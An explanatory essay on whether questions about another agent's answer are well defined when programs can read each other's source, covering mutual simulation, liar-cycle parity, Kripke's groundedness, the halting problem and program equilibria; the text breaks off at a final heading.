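# Questions About Another Agent's Answer When Each Agent Can Read the Other's Program

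## What is being asked, and what could "well defined" mean here?

Logicians, computer scientists and game theorists often model an agent as a computer program, a fixed text that turns each input into an output. This lets them ask precisely what one agent can find out about another, since a program's text and input together determine what it does. If two such agents have each other's texts, then for many questions each can predict what the other will do. Difficulties start when an agent is asked about the other's answer and that answer depends on its own reply.

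In the smallest example with two agents, agent A is asked question Q: "Will B answer yes to question R?" Agent B is asked question R: "Will A answer no to question Q?" Each agent has the full text of both programs and can answer only yes or no. To be correct, A has to give the same answer as B, and B has to give a different answer from A.

People who meet this example tend to ask whether Q is "well defined". They may want to know whether Q has a true answer, whether A could give that answer, or whether anyone could write a program that answers every question of this sort. These questions can have different answers, so it helps to state the example exactly before considering each one separately.

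### Agents as programs

A takes question Q and the texts of the two programs as input. It then prints "yes", prints "no", or runs forever and prints nothing, which we call silence. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) likewise says that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can accept its input, reject it or loop. Neither agent receives the other's answer as an input, so each has to work from the question and the program texts.

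Open-source game theory studies games whose players submit programs that read one another, and it uses nearly the same model. In the games that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes, the players exchange code before play, and each program receives its opponent's source code as an input. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(A‖B) for the action that program A outputs when given the text of program B. The expression has a value only if A stops, so they admit only "mutually halting" sets of programs, in which every program stops when run on every other. This assumption rules out silence, but the story of A and B doesn't include it, and two agents that try to run each other may never stop.

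It is easy to see how A could get B's text, since somebody can simply pass it in. How a program could get hold of its own text, with no help from outside, is less obvious. The tutorial *Self Aware Programs* starts with the attempts that fail. A program consisting of the word "Print" and a passage in quotation marks is always longer than the passage it prints, so it can never print the whole of itself. The way out is to use one passage twice, once as an instruction and once as quoted material:

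> Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks: "Print the following words, then print them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out this instruction ends up with an exact copy of it. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine.

The trick works for any task, of which printing is the simplest. In the 1930s the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem: for every task that takes a program text and some further input, there is a program that performs the task with its own text as the program text. Fenner gives a short proof. It uses a builder, a program that takes any text *m* and outputs a new program with two steps. The new program first runs *m* on *m* and calls the result *t*, then does the task with *t*. When the builder is given its own text, it outputs a program whose first step is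 to run the builder on the builder's text. That is the same computation that produced the program, so *t* is the program's own text.

Fenner also proves a version for pairs, which goes back to the logician Raymond Smullyan. For any two tasks, there are two programs, one for each task, that can each use both programs' texts. So A and B can each have the other's text without infinite nesting, and the example's set-up is sound.

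The EECS 70 course notes *Self-Reference and Uncomputability* call a program with access to its own description "self-aware". The term is too strong, because the program only has access to its source code, which doesn't state what the code will output. To determine the output, the program must do some work, such as running the code or proving something about it.

### One of the two is wrong

Suppose both agents answer. A's yes to Q is right when B says yes to R, and A's no is right when B says no, so A is right if and only if the two answers are the same. B's question has a "no" in it, which reverses the condition. B's yes is right when A says no, and B's no is right when A says yes, so B is right if and only if the two answers differ.

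| A's answer to Q | B's answer to R | Is A right? | Is B right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Yes: B does answer yes | No: A does not answer no |
| yes | no | No: B does not answer yes | Yes: A does not answer no |
| no | yes | No: B does answer yes | Yes: A does answer no |
| no | no | Yes: B does not answer yes | No: A does answer no |

Two answers are either the same or different, so exactly one agent is wrong in every row. This doesn't depend on how the programs work. If both agents answer, better programs, faster machines or longer study of the source code can change which agent is wrong, but they can't make both agents right.

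The words "if both agents answer" matter because when one agent never answers, the other can answer correctly, so neither answers falsely. Suppose that B runs forever. Then B does not answer yes to R, so the true answer to Q is no, and A can correctly say so. In the same way, B can correctly say no if A never answers.

The example has the same structure as the postcard paradox, in which the front of a card reads "the sentence on the back side is true" and the back reads "the sentence on the front side is false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) records that the card is often named after Philip Jourdain, that Roy Sorensen credits it to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry, and that John Buridan had a puzzle of the same structure in the fourteenth century. Whether each side of the card is true depends only on the other side, so a failure to fit the two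 together is a contradiction. An agent's answer, however, is an event. The program prints a word, and the word may be false, so the same failure means only that A or B has made a mistake. The usual account of questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, likewise allows a direct answer to be false.

The contradiction returns only if we insist that both agents are right. *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) traces the reasoning for the pair of sentences, and the same reasoning applies to the agents. Suppose B truthfully answers yes. Then A answers no. If A's no is true, B answers no. If B's no is true, A answers yes, and if that is true, B answers yes, as at the start. The reasoning can repeat these four steps indefinitely, but the agents do not go through the cycle themselves, since each prints one word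 or none.

### Rings of questions

Two agents are a special case of a ring of any number of agents, where each is asked about the next agent's answer. Some get a "yes" question ("Will the next agent answer yes?") and others a "no" question ("Will the next agent answer no?"). If they all answer, the number of wrong answers is odd exactly when the number of "no" questions is odd.

The proof takes a little arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Write *x*ᵢ for the answer of agent *i*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if agent *i* has a "no" question and 0 otherwise. The true answer to agent *i*'s question is then *x*ᵢ₊₁ + *s*ᵢ, which is the next agent's answer, flipped if the question has a "no" in it. Agent *i* is wrong when the answer given and the true one differ, that is, when

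*e*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁ + *s*ᵢ

comes to 1. Now add up the *e*ᵢ all the way round. Each agent's answer turns up twice in the sum, once as that agent's own answer and once as the thing the previous agent has to get right, and since 1 + 1 = 0 the answers cancel. Only the *s*ᵢ remain. So the errors and the "no" questions are either both odd in number or both even.

If exactly one of the questions put to A and B is a "no" question, the number of errors must be odd, so exactly one of them errs. A ring can also have a single member, who is asked "Will you answer no to this question?" and is wrong whichever answer it gives. In a ring of a hundred agents with a single "no" question, at least one agent errs, but it need not be the one asked that question. If we fix any one agent's answer and work backwards round the ring, giving every other agent the true answer, the agent we started with is the one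 that errs.

Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, states the same fact as equations. A liar cycle is a list of sentences, each of which calls the next one true, except that the last calls the first one false. The equations are *x*₁ = *x*₂, *x*₂ = *x*₃ and so on to *x*ₙ = not-*x*₁. Any *n* − 1 of them can hold together, but not all *n*. Abramsky compares such cases to the Penrose tribar, an impossible triangle in which each corner looks like a sound joint but the whole could not exist as a solid object. Likewise, neither Q nor R is faulty on its own.

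Logicians who study paradox have also found the parity rule. In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of the Semantic Paradoxes*, Beringer and Schindler (2017) draw an arrow from each sentence to each sentence it is about, and mark it plus if the reference is positive and minus if it is negative. They find that a cycle of arrows can produce a paradox only if it contains an odd number of minuses.

If Q stays the same but B is instead asked, "Will A answer yes to question Q?", each agent is right if and only if their answers match. Ruet (2015), in *Negative local feedbacks in Boolean networks*, cites the corresponding result for networks of on-off switches that influence one another, which biologists use to model genes. A fixed point of such a network is a state that stays the same when every switch follows its rule. A network that is just one cycle has two fixed points if the number of negative influences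 is even and none if it is odd. For the two agents, the rule is "give the true answer", and the two fixed points are yes/yes and no/no.

So the yes/yes variant produces no contradiction, but the wording of the questions does not favour one pair of answers over the other. Someone who knows only the questions cannot tell what the agents will answer, even assuming both will be right, because that depends on their programs.

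An even count doesn't guarantee that the agents are right, either. If each is asked a "no" question about the other, both are right when one says yes and the other says no. But if A and B are copies of one program that can't distinguish their inputs, they will give the same answer, and both will be wrong.

### What B will answer and what B would answer

Q is about what B *will* answer, which assumes that someone asks B the question R. If nobody does, B never answers yes to R, so the true answer to Q is no. "Would B answer yes if someone asked R?" is a different question, and its answer could still be yes.

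For a fixed program without any element of chance, the hypothetical question is as well defined as the factual one, because the text and the input determine what happens when the program runs, whether or not anyone runs it. For other answerers, it may not be. *Two Agents, One Prompt, and Your Weight* (Mossel and Schreiber, 2025) reworks the puzzle of the two guards, one truthful and one a liar, so that the visitor wants to learn their own weight. The classical question "What would you say if I asked how much I weigh?" now fails because there are many wrong numbers, and a liar who picks among them by no consistent rule has no particular number that he would have said. If the liar instead follows a rule, such as always adding ten kilograms, the hypothetical works again. Either guard, when asked what the other would say, gives the true weight plus ten.

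Wheeler and Barahona use the same gap in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved*. One of the gods in their puzzle answers, or keeps silent, at random. They ask a truthful god whether it and the random god would give the same answer if asked whether Lisbon is south of Oxford. The truthful god cannot answer, although there is no doubt that Lisbon is south of Oxford.

In the example, A and B are fixed programs and somebody does ask them both, so "will" and "would" agree. They can differ if we ask what B would have answered had A answered differently. With the same input, A could give a different answer only if its text were different, and B reads A's text. B might then have answered differently too, and we can find out whether it would only from B's program.

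### Three senses of "well defined"

A question is determinate if the two programs fix its true answer, whether or not anyone can work that answer out. If B's program, on question R, would run for a century and then print "yes", then Q already has the answer yes today.

Whether the agent who is asked the question could answer it correctly is a separate matter. A question is correctly answerable by an agent if the agent could give an answer that is true once the agent has given it. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) gives an example in which a god who must always speak the truth is asked "Are you going to answer 'ja' to this question?", in a language where "ja" means no. Neither yes nor no would be true once the god had said it, so the god's head explodes. A bystander can correctly say that the answer is no, because the god did not answer "ja".

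Whether A could have answered Q correctly depends on B's program. "Could" here means that some program put in A's place would answer correctly, with B's text unchanged. If B's program ignores its input and prints "yes", A can be right by saying yes. If B's program instead works out what A will say and answers R truthfully, B's answer is always the opposite of A's, so whichever word A prints is wrong. Q is worded the same in both cases and, as long as both programs stop, has a determinate answer in both, but A could have answered it correctly only in the first.

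"Decidable in general" applies to kinds of question. The explainer *The Halting Problem* defines a problem as a yes/no question about a given input, and calls an algorithm a solution if it gives the appropriate answer. The algorithm must do this for every input, so a kind of question about agents is decidable in general if one total program, meaning a program that always stops with an answer, answers it correctly for every pair of agents. A single question with a determinate answer always passes this test, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. An undecidability proof is therefore about the whole family of questions, and it doesn't settle whether any particular one has an answer.

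Much of the dispute about such questions comes from mixing up these senses. Olcott (2023), in the forum post *Self Referential Undecidability Construed as Incorrect Questions*, starts from a fair point, that it can matter who has to answer. The post then claims that a yes/no question is "incorrect" if the person who faces it has no correct answer to give, and applies the same reasoning to decision problems. The exploding god is a counterexample to the claim, since the bystander answers the supposedly incorrect question without difficulty. Applying the reasoning to decision problems confuses one agent's predicament with a demand on a single program across all cases.

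A more recent paper, *Paradoxes Are Not Contradictions* (2026), accepts that "paradoxical programs", which are built to defeat whatever tries to predict them, are logically well formed. But it argues that a universal halting decider can be meaningfully discussed only once these programs are excluded. One can study the programs that remain, but once started, an excluded program still either halts or runs forever, so the question of whether it halts has a true answer.

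## Do two fixed programs always settle the question?

A question about B's answer is determinate if the two programs fix its true answer, and there is a short argument that they always do. Given both programs' texts and inputs, each step of a run follows from the step before, so the run can go only one way. Either B eventually prints "yes" or "no" and stops, or it never does and stays silent. The true answer to Q is yes if B prints "yes", and no otherwise.

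Work on open-source games relies on the same idea. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) defines the outcome of a game as the pair of moves two agents make when each runs with the other's source code as input.

The argument assumes that a program's text and input alone determine its answer. A commenter on the forum post *reformalizing pd* points out that one instruction code could mean "if equal" on one machine and "if not equal" on another, so two agents could exchange program texts and still not know what the other will do. Chance can also affect the answer. In a 2013 contest between programs that could read each other, reported in *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 because some of their opponents chose at random. A and B don't use chance or read a clock, and we can assume everyone agrees on what the instructions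 mean.

### Two programs that run each other

The easiest pair to check is one where both programs ignore their input, because reading the code is enough to know what each prints. If A always prints "yes" and B always prints "no", the true answer to Q is no, so A is wrong and B is right.

Now suppose that each agent tries to find out what the other will do by running it:

- A, when asked Q, runs B on R and prints whatever B prints.
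- B, when asked R, runs A on Q and prints the opposite of whatever A prints.

Both look like sensible ways to get the right answer. This is what happens when somebody asks A:

```
A starts on Q
  A runs B on R
    B runs A on Q
      A runs B on R
        B runs A on Q
          ...
```

A can't print anything until it has B's answer to copy, and B can't until it has A's answer to reverse. Each run starts another, so none of them ever returns an answer.

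We can prove this without watching the run forever. Suppose A answered after exactly 1,000 steps. Those steps would include a complete run of B, which would therefore take fewer than 1,000. B's run would in turn include a complete run of A on Q, which would take fewer steps still. But that is the same program with the same input, so it must take exactly 1,000 steps. The same contradiction follows from any other number, so A never answers, and neither does B.

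This argument does not depend on the reversal in B's program. Two agents that both copy would also run forever, as would a copying agent that meets a copy of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) notes the same regress for agents that simulate each other before they choose a move. This regress is also why Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on programs that look for proofs instead. Another way to avoid it is to let each program sometimes answer without simulating, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes.

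### What is true when neither agent answers

Neither agent prints anything, so the true answer to both Q and R is no. Both questions have a definite answer, although neither agent ever gives it. A bystander who has followed the argument about the 1,000 steps can answer both correctly.

Silence also means that "Will B answer yes?" and "Will B answer no?" can have the same true answer. Exactly one has the true answer yes if B is sure to answer, but both have the true answer no if B is silent. This is why the parity rule fails here. Q and R contain one "no" question between them, so the rule predicts one wrong answer, but there are no answers, so none are wrong. The rule's arithmetic assumes that every agent answers and so can be given a 0 or a 1.

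"No" is the true answer only as long as A doesn't give it. Since A has both texts, a programmer could make it detect the loop and print "no", but this would make the answer false, because B runs A and would reverse the "no" and print "yes". The bystander doesn't have this problem, because B doesn't run the bystander.

Game theorists also have to decide what payoffs the players get when a program gives no answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the outcome and the payoffs undefined if the programs don't halt against each other. In the 2013 contest, a program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if that program had defected. Whether the two programs halt is a fact that doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

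### Step limits and default answers

The obvious fix is to give each agent a time limit. Suppose each runs the other for at most a million steps and prints "no" if no answer has arrived by then. An agent can finish in under a million steps only if it sees the other finish in fewer still, so neither does. Both reach the limit and print "no", which makes A right and B wrong. If we change B's default to "yes", B is right and A is wrong.

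Unequal limits change which agent is right. If A's limit is long enough to cover B's whole run, A simulates B until B reaches its limit and prints its default, then correctly prints the same answer. If B has the longer limit, B simulates A until A reaches its limit and prints its default, then correctly prints the opposite. Extra computing time therefore helps whichever agent has it, but it can't make both right.

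We could also limit how deeply the runs are nested by giving each run a counter. If the counter is zero, the agent prints "no" immediately. Otherwise it runs the other agent with the counter one lower, then copies or reverses the result as before.

| Counter at the start | A prints | B prints | Who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | A |
| 1 | no | yes | B |
| 2 | yes | yes | A |
| 3 | yes | no | B |
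| 4 | no | no | A |

From here the pattern repeats every four rows. These are the same four combinations as in the reasoning about the postcard paradox, except that each now belongs to a different pair of programs, and in each pair both agents stop. Q has a definite answer in every row, but the answers don't approach a final value as the counter rises. The limited programs therefore don't approximate an answer from the unlimited A and B, because the unlimited pair doesn't answer.

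An opponent can also exploit a time limit, because running out of time doesn't show that the other program will never answer. If B waits until A has given up and then prints "yes", A's default "no" is false. Several entries in the 2013 contest used timers to abandon long simulations, and one entry exploited slow simulators by waiting nine seconds and then defecting against almost everyone. When a participant later reran the whole contest a hundred times, that entry had the highest average score.

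### The programs as equations

We can also work out these results by treating each program as an equation. Write *a* for what A prints and *b* for what B prints. The pair in which A copies and B reverses becomes

*a* = *b*, *b* = not-*a*.

If yes and no are the only possible values, the equations have no solution, since *a* would have to equal not-*a*. We can therefore add a third value, ⊥, for "no answer". An agent that waits forever for an answer gives no answer itself, so not-⊥ is ⊥. The equations now have exactly one solution, *a* = *b* = ⊥.

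When both agents copy, the equations are *a* = *b* and *b* = *a*, and their three solutions are both yes, both no and both ⊥. The step-counting argument shows that the programs actually produce both ⊥. To find this solution by a general method, we start with ⊥ for every agent, compute new values from the right-hand sides of the equations, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is called the *least fixed point*, because every yes or no in it also appears in every other fixed point.

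The method starts from (⊥, ⊥). If A copies B's answer and B always prints "yes", the first round gives (⊥, yes), because B's answer doesn't depend on A's. The second gives (yes, yes), because A can now copy B's answer, and after that nothing changes. For the other two pairs, the first round gives (⊥, ⊥) again, so the calculation stops there.

| A's rule | B's rule | All fixed points (A, B) | Least fixed point |
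|---|---|---|---|
| copy B | reverse A | (⊥, ⊥) | (⊥, ⊥) |
| copy B | copy A | (⊥, ⊥), (yes, yes), (no, no) | (⊥, ⊥) |
| copy B | always yes | (yes, yes) | (yes, yes) |

The least fixed point matches what the programs do because each round adds one level of simulation. An answer appears in the first round if the agent can give it without simulating any agent, in the second if it needs one level of simulation, and so on. A program that stops uses only finitely many levels, so its answer must appear in some round. The solution in which both copying agents say yes never appears, because each agent could say yes only after the other had.

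The method works only if replacing a ⊥ with an answer never changes an agent's own output from one word to another, though it may change that output from ⊥ to a word. Copying and reversing both meet this condition. The rule "print yes if B prints yes, and print no if B prints no or prints nothing" does not, because A would have to print "no" while B was still running and then change it to "yes" if B printed "yes". A would have to follow this rule to answer Q correctly in every case, but no program can do so just by running B and waiting.

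### Kripke's ungrounded sentences

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the logician Saul Kripke used the same kind of calculation to explain why some sentences about truth go wrong. He imagines teaching the word "true" to somebody who doesn't know it. The learner may call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself. They can start with "snow is white", which doesn't contain the word, and call it true. If "snow is white" appeared in a certain newspaper, they can then assert "Some sentence in that newspaper is true", and call that true as well.

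At each stage more sentences get a truth value, and none loses the one it has. Eventually the process reaches a fixed point, where it assigns no more truth values. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a truth value by then, and ungrounded if it doesn't.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", and the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", are both ungrounded, but they differ in the same way as the first two rows of the table. The liar has no truth value in any fixed point, and Kripke calls only such sentences "paradoxical". The truth-teller is true in some fixed points and false in others, so it can be given a value, but the choice is arbitrary. The logician Melvin Fitting notes that it has no value even in the largest fixed point that avoids arbitrary choices.

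Kripke also argued that we can't always spot a troublesome sentence from its wording. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally we could check this by going through what Nixon said. But if exactly half of Nixon's other assertions are true, and the remaining one is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", then Jones's remark becomes paradoxical (assuming Jones has said nothing else about Watergate that is false). Likewise, we have to look at B's program to tell whether A will get stuck if it runs B, because the wording of Q doesn't tell us.

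Two sentences can refer to each other and both be grounded. In another of Kripke's examples, Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate elsewhere, then Nixon's sentence is false, whether or not Dean's sentence about Nixon is true. We can then settle Dean's sentence. Similarly, two programs can refer to each other and both stop. Suppose A runs B, and B first checks whether 7 is prime, prints "yes" if it is, and runs A only if it isn't. Since 7 is prime, B stops without running A, and then A stops too.

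The likeness does not extend to what is true in the stuck cases. On Kripke's account, the liar is neither true nor false. But "B will answer yes to R" is a sentence about behaviour, so it is false if the run never produces a "yes". Its counterpart in Kripke's theory is a statement about the liar, that the process eventually makes the liar true, and this statement is also false.

Kripke can make that statement only in a second language, used to talk about the first. In the first language nobody can truly say that the liar is not true, because under its rules denying that a sentence is true amounts to denying the sentence itself. This limit has exceptions, and *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) gives conditions under which a language can describe its own ungrounded sentences. Q needs no second language. A third program that prints "no" when asked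 Q is right, and it uses the same word as A and B.

Kripke's process also differs from a running program in that it can continue after infinitely many stages. Take the endless series "snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. The sentence "Every sentence in this series is true" gets its value only after all the sentences in the series have theirs. It is grounded, but a program that checked the series one sentence at a time before printing an answer would never print one.

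### Does stopping against yourself help?

Duclaux and colleagues ensure that every program answers by admitting only sets of programs that all halt against one another. A participant in the *reformalizing pd* discussion conjectured that if each of two programs halts against a copy of itself, they also halt against each other. If so, contest organisers could check programs one at a time, requiring only that each halt against itself.

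Another participant soon found a counterexample. One program compares its opponent's text with its own. If they match, it cooperates at once. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies the result. A second version differs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Each version stops against itself, but when the two meet, their texts don't match, so they run each other forever.

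The proposer replied that the conjecture was about a different contest, where each program can run itself and its opponent but can't read either one's code. The critic then offered another pair of programs. One always defects. The other cooperates immediately with probability 1/2, and otherwise keeps simulating its opponent until the simulated opponent cooperates. The second program eventually stops against itself, but against the constant defector it runs forever half the time. The proposer accepted the counterexample.

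If we also rule out chance, and a program can run only the two sealed objects, the conjecture is true but not much use, because only constant programs pass the test. When a program plays itself, both objects are copies of it. If it simulates either one before answering, the simulation repeats the match it is already in, and it never stops. A program that stops against itself must therefore answer without simulating anything, so it gets no information about its opponent and gives the same answer against everyone.

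When agents can read each other's programs, whether they halt depends on the pair. Knowing how A and B each behave with a copy of themselves isn't enough to determine whether either will answer when paired with the other.

### Descriptions that are not programs

Some people who say that Q has no answer imagine A as "whatever answers Q correctly" and B as "whatever answers R correctly". These are specifications, which state a condition that a program should meet but not what the program does. If that is all we know about A and B, the argument at the start of this section doesn't apply, because there are no program texts to run.

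A specification can look like a program. A comment under the forum post *ai cooperation in practice* discusses the rule `my.C = (my.C == your.C)`, which is meant to express "I cooperate if and only if our moves match". Against an opponent that always defects, the rule requires me to cooperate exactly when I defect, which is impossible. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it requires me to cooperate exactly when I cooperate, which is true whatever I do. The rule has no solution in the first case and two in the second, so it doesn't determine my move in either.

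The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about players who can see each other's strategies. If one player's strategy is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of moves fits both strategies. If both want to imitate, two pairs of moves fit, and nothing determines which pair they play. The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided these cases by arranging strategies in levels, so that a player can respond only to strategies from a lower level. The philosopher Peter Danielson instead treated players as computer programs that can read and run one another. According to the encyclopedia, what happens when an imitator program meets an opposer depends on the details of their code, and they may loop forever without making a move.

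Those details can matter a great deal. Danielson wanted a player that cooperates if the other would cooperate in return, and defects otherwise. That description doesn't make clear what such a player does when it meets another of the same kind, or whether it moves at all. Danielson wrote a program that comes close to the description and cooperates with itself, but it still can't make a move against some opponents.

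So the sceptic is right about agents described only as always correct. No two programs can both answer and both be right about Q and R, so no pair fits that description, and the question of what such agents would say has no answer. If we require only that neither agent ever answers falsely, many pairs qualify, including the two that run each other forever. For all of these pairs the true answer to Q is no, because B never prints "yes". B could truthfully print "yes" only if A printed "no", and A's "no" would then be false. But this requirement still doesn't determine what the agents do. Both may be silent, or one may be silent while the other correctly prints "no".

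## What does the halting problem show about predicting another agent?

The halting problem is the task of telling, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case, and people often object that A would have to do it to predict B from B's source code. The result goes back to Alan Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which also proves that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Whether an agent will ever print "yes" is almost exactly the same question.

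So the objection is right that no program can predict every agent, but it doesn't follow that there is an agent nobody can predict, or that Q has no answer.

### The contrarian

Suppose we ask every agent the same question, so that a predictor needs only the agent's text. Let P be any total program that reads this text and predicts whether the agent will answer yes. Using P, we can write an agent C that does the opposite of whatever P predicts:

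```
C, when asked the question:
  run P on C's own text
  if P outputs "yes", print "no"
  if P outputs "no", print "yes"
```

C contains a copy of P, and Kleene's recursion theorem lets C use its own text. Since P always stops, C always gets past its first line and prints an answer. That answer is the opposite of P's output, so P is wrong about C. We assumed only that P always stops with a prediction, so every total predictor is wrong about some agent.

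Strachey (1965) published a very short version of this proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details. Strachey's routine runs a supposed halting tester on its own code. If the tester returns "stops", the routine loops forever, and otherwise it stops. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, later used a computer to check a proof of the theorem. Hehner, in *Problems with the Halting Problem*, still objects that the definition of a halting tester is either incomplete or inconsistent.

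### Every predictor fails somewhere, but no agent defeats them all

Consider three simple predictors:

- P₁ always predicts "yes".
- P₂ always predicts "no".
- P₃ runs the agent for up to a million steps and predicts whatever it prints. If the agent hasn't printed anything by then, P₃ predicts "no".

Each predictor has its own contrarian. C₁ prints "no" and C₂ prints "yes". P₃ runs C₃ for a million steps, but C₃ can't answer in that time because it is waiting for P₃ to finish. P₃ therefore predicts "no", and C₃ prints "yes".

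| Predictor | Prediction for C₁, which prints "no" | Prediction for C₂, which prints "yes" | Prediction for C₃, which prints "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | yes (wrong) | yes (right) | yes (right) |
| P₂ | no (right) | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| P₃ | no (right) | yes (right) | no (wrong) |

Each predictor is wrong about its own contrarian, so every cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right is an error. This is why logicians call the proof a diagonal argument. But every column also contains a correct prediction, because either P₁ or P₂ is right about any agent we choose. So there is no agent that every predictor gets wrong.

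P₁ and P₂ are right only by luck, but we can also repair P so that it is right about C for a good reason. The repaired predictor first compares the agent's text with C's. If they match, it runs P on C and outputs the opposite of P's answer, which is what C will print. For any other text, it outputs whatever P does.

The repaired predictor is also a total program, so it has a contrarian too. We can repair it again, but that produces another contrarian. We could write a program that makes all these repairs automatically. Each contrarian contains the predictor it defeats, so each one's text is longer than the last, and the program can stop looking for a match once the contrarians are longer than the text it was given. But this program is also total, so the same construction produces an agent it gets wrong. Turing made a similar point about the list of correct verdicts on all machines. He thought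 it possible that any given number of them could be calculated, "but not by a uniform process".

No pair of programs defeats every predictor. If B computes A's prediction of B's answer and prints the opposite, every A that answers is wrong, even though B's text never changes. But B's answer also depends on A's text, and once we have chosen both programs, a third program can predict that answer.

### Running the agent and waiting

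The most obvious way to predict an agent is to run it and report what it prints. Any prediction made this way is correct, but the method never produces one for an agent that runs forever.

Fenner asks students to work out what happens when a machine runs itself and then does the opposite. This machine is the contrarian for prediction by simulation. It never answers, for the same reason that A and B never answer when they run each other. The true answer to "Will it answer yes?" is therefore no, but the simulation never returns that answer.

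Even predictors that don't always stop fail on their contrarians. If the predictor gives an answer about its contrarian, the answer is wrong. If it runs forever, so does the contrarian, and the predictor never gives the correct answer, "no, it doesn't stop". A predictor that is never wrong must therefore run forever on its own contrarian. Anyone who knows that the predictor is never wrong can work this out and add "no" for that agent to the predictor's answers without introducing an error.

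Turing's own proof also used a machine that gets stuck on itself. He thought that a proof by reversal would be simpler, but that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". Instead, he supposed that a tester could tell whether any given machine would print digits forever, and used it to build a machine that copies digits from others. This machine goes through a numbered list of all machines and skips those that the tester rejects. It copies the first digit of the first machine that passes, the second digit of the second machine that passes, and so on.

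Eventually the copying machine reaches its own number on the list. If the tester passes it, the machine has to compute its own next digit before it can copy that digit, so it gets stuck. If the tester rejects it, the machine skips itself and keeps printing forever. The tester is wrong in both cases, although nothing in the machine reverses an answer.

If B is guaranteed to answer, a bystander can learn the answer by running B and waiting. But the guarantee doesn't give us a total predictor that is right about every agent that answers. A total predictor must also stop when given an agent that never answers, so it can't wait forever. Every total predictor is wrong about its own contrarian, and the guarantee covers that contrarian because it always answers.

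### Agents that don't reverse anything

Contrarians can make it seem that prediction is hard only when an agent sets out to defeat the predictor. We can also build a hard-to-predict agent from any program M, with no predictor inside it:

```
run M
when M stops, print "yes"
```

This agent answers yes exactly when the program M stops. A total program that correctly predicted every such agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, M could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says that there is no such number, so predicting the agent means finding out whether the conjecture is true.

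B could ignore A, run M and then print "yes". The true answer to Q would then be yes if M stops and no if it doesn't. So no total program answers Q correctly for every pair of agents, or even for every pair in which B ignores A.

The reduction also works in the other direction. If we had a program that solved the halting problem, we could predict any agent by first checking whether it stops. If it doesn't, we predict "no", and if it does, we run it and report its answer. This is why *The Halting Problem* lists "Will the program ever print out a 5?" among the questions equivalent to halting.

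Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no total program can correctly sort all programs into these two groups. The proof uses a more general contrarian. Suppose a program could tell whether any given agent ever cooperates. We could then write an agent that runs this program on its own text, always defects if the result is "cooperates", and always cooperates if the result is "never cooperates".

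The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print". Contest organisers can still accept only programs in a restricted form that makes their behaviour easy to check.

### Predictors with a time limit

Diagonal arguments work even when every program halts. Suppose P always gives its prediction within 1,000 steps. Its contrarian runs P and then reverses the result, which takes perhaps another 10 steps. The contrarian therefore answers within 1,010 steps, and P is always wrong about it. A predictor with 2,000 steps can run this contrarian to the end and report its answer. (Simulating a step usually takes more than one step, so the real margins would be larger.) The larger predictor has its own contrarian, which needs slightly more than 2,000 steps.

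Computer scientists use this argument to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which says that programs can solve more problems given enough extra time. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, prove it for programs whose running time is at most proportional to *n*, the length of their input. Their program D reads the text of another program, runs that program on the same text for *n*¹·⁴ steps, and outputs the opposite of its answer. If the program hasn't answered by then, D outputs 0.

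No program whose running time is proportional to *n* can do what D does, but a program with *n*¹·⁵ steps can. Simulating one of the faster programs takes a number of steps proportional to at most *n* log *n*, which grows more slowly than *n*¹·⁴. D may still run out of time if the program's text is short. But every program has infinitely many versions that do the same thing, such as versions with extra comments, so we can choose one long enough for D to finish. D then outputs the opposite of that program's answer.

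Every program here stops, so questions about an agent's answer are decidable. Whether one agent can predict another depends on which has more computing time. If no agent can take more than 1,000 steps, a predictor with a much higher limit can correctly predict all of them, but none of the agents has time to do what that predictor does.

The halting problem is undecidable for machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have only finite memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever, and a predictor with enough extra memory can detect this. Waiting for a repeat isn't practical, though, because a computer with just a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

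### Would an oracle help?

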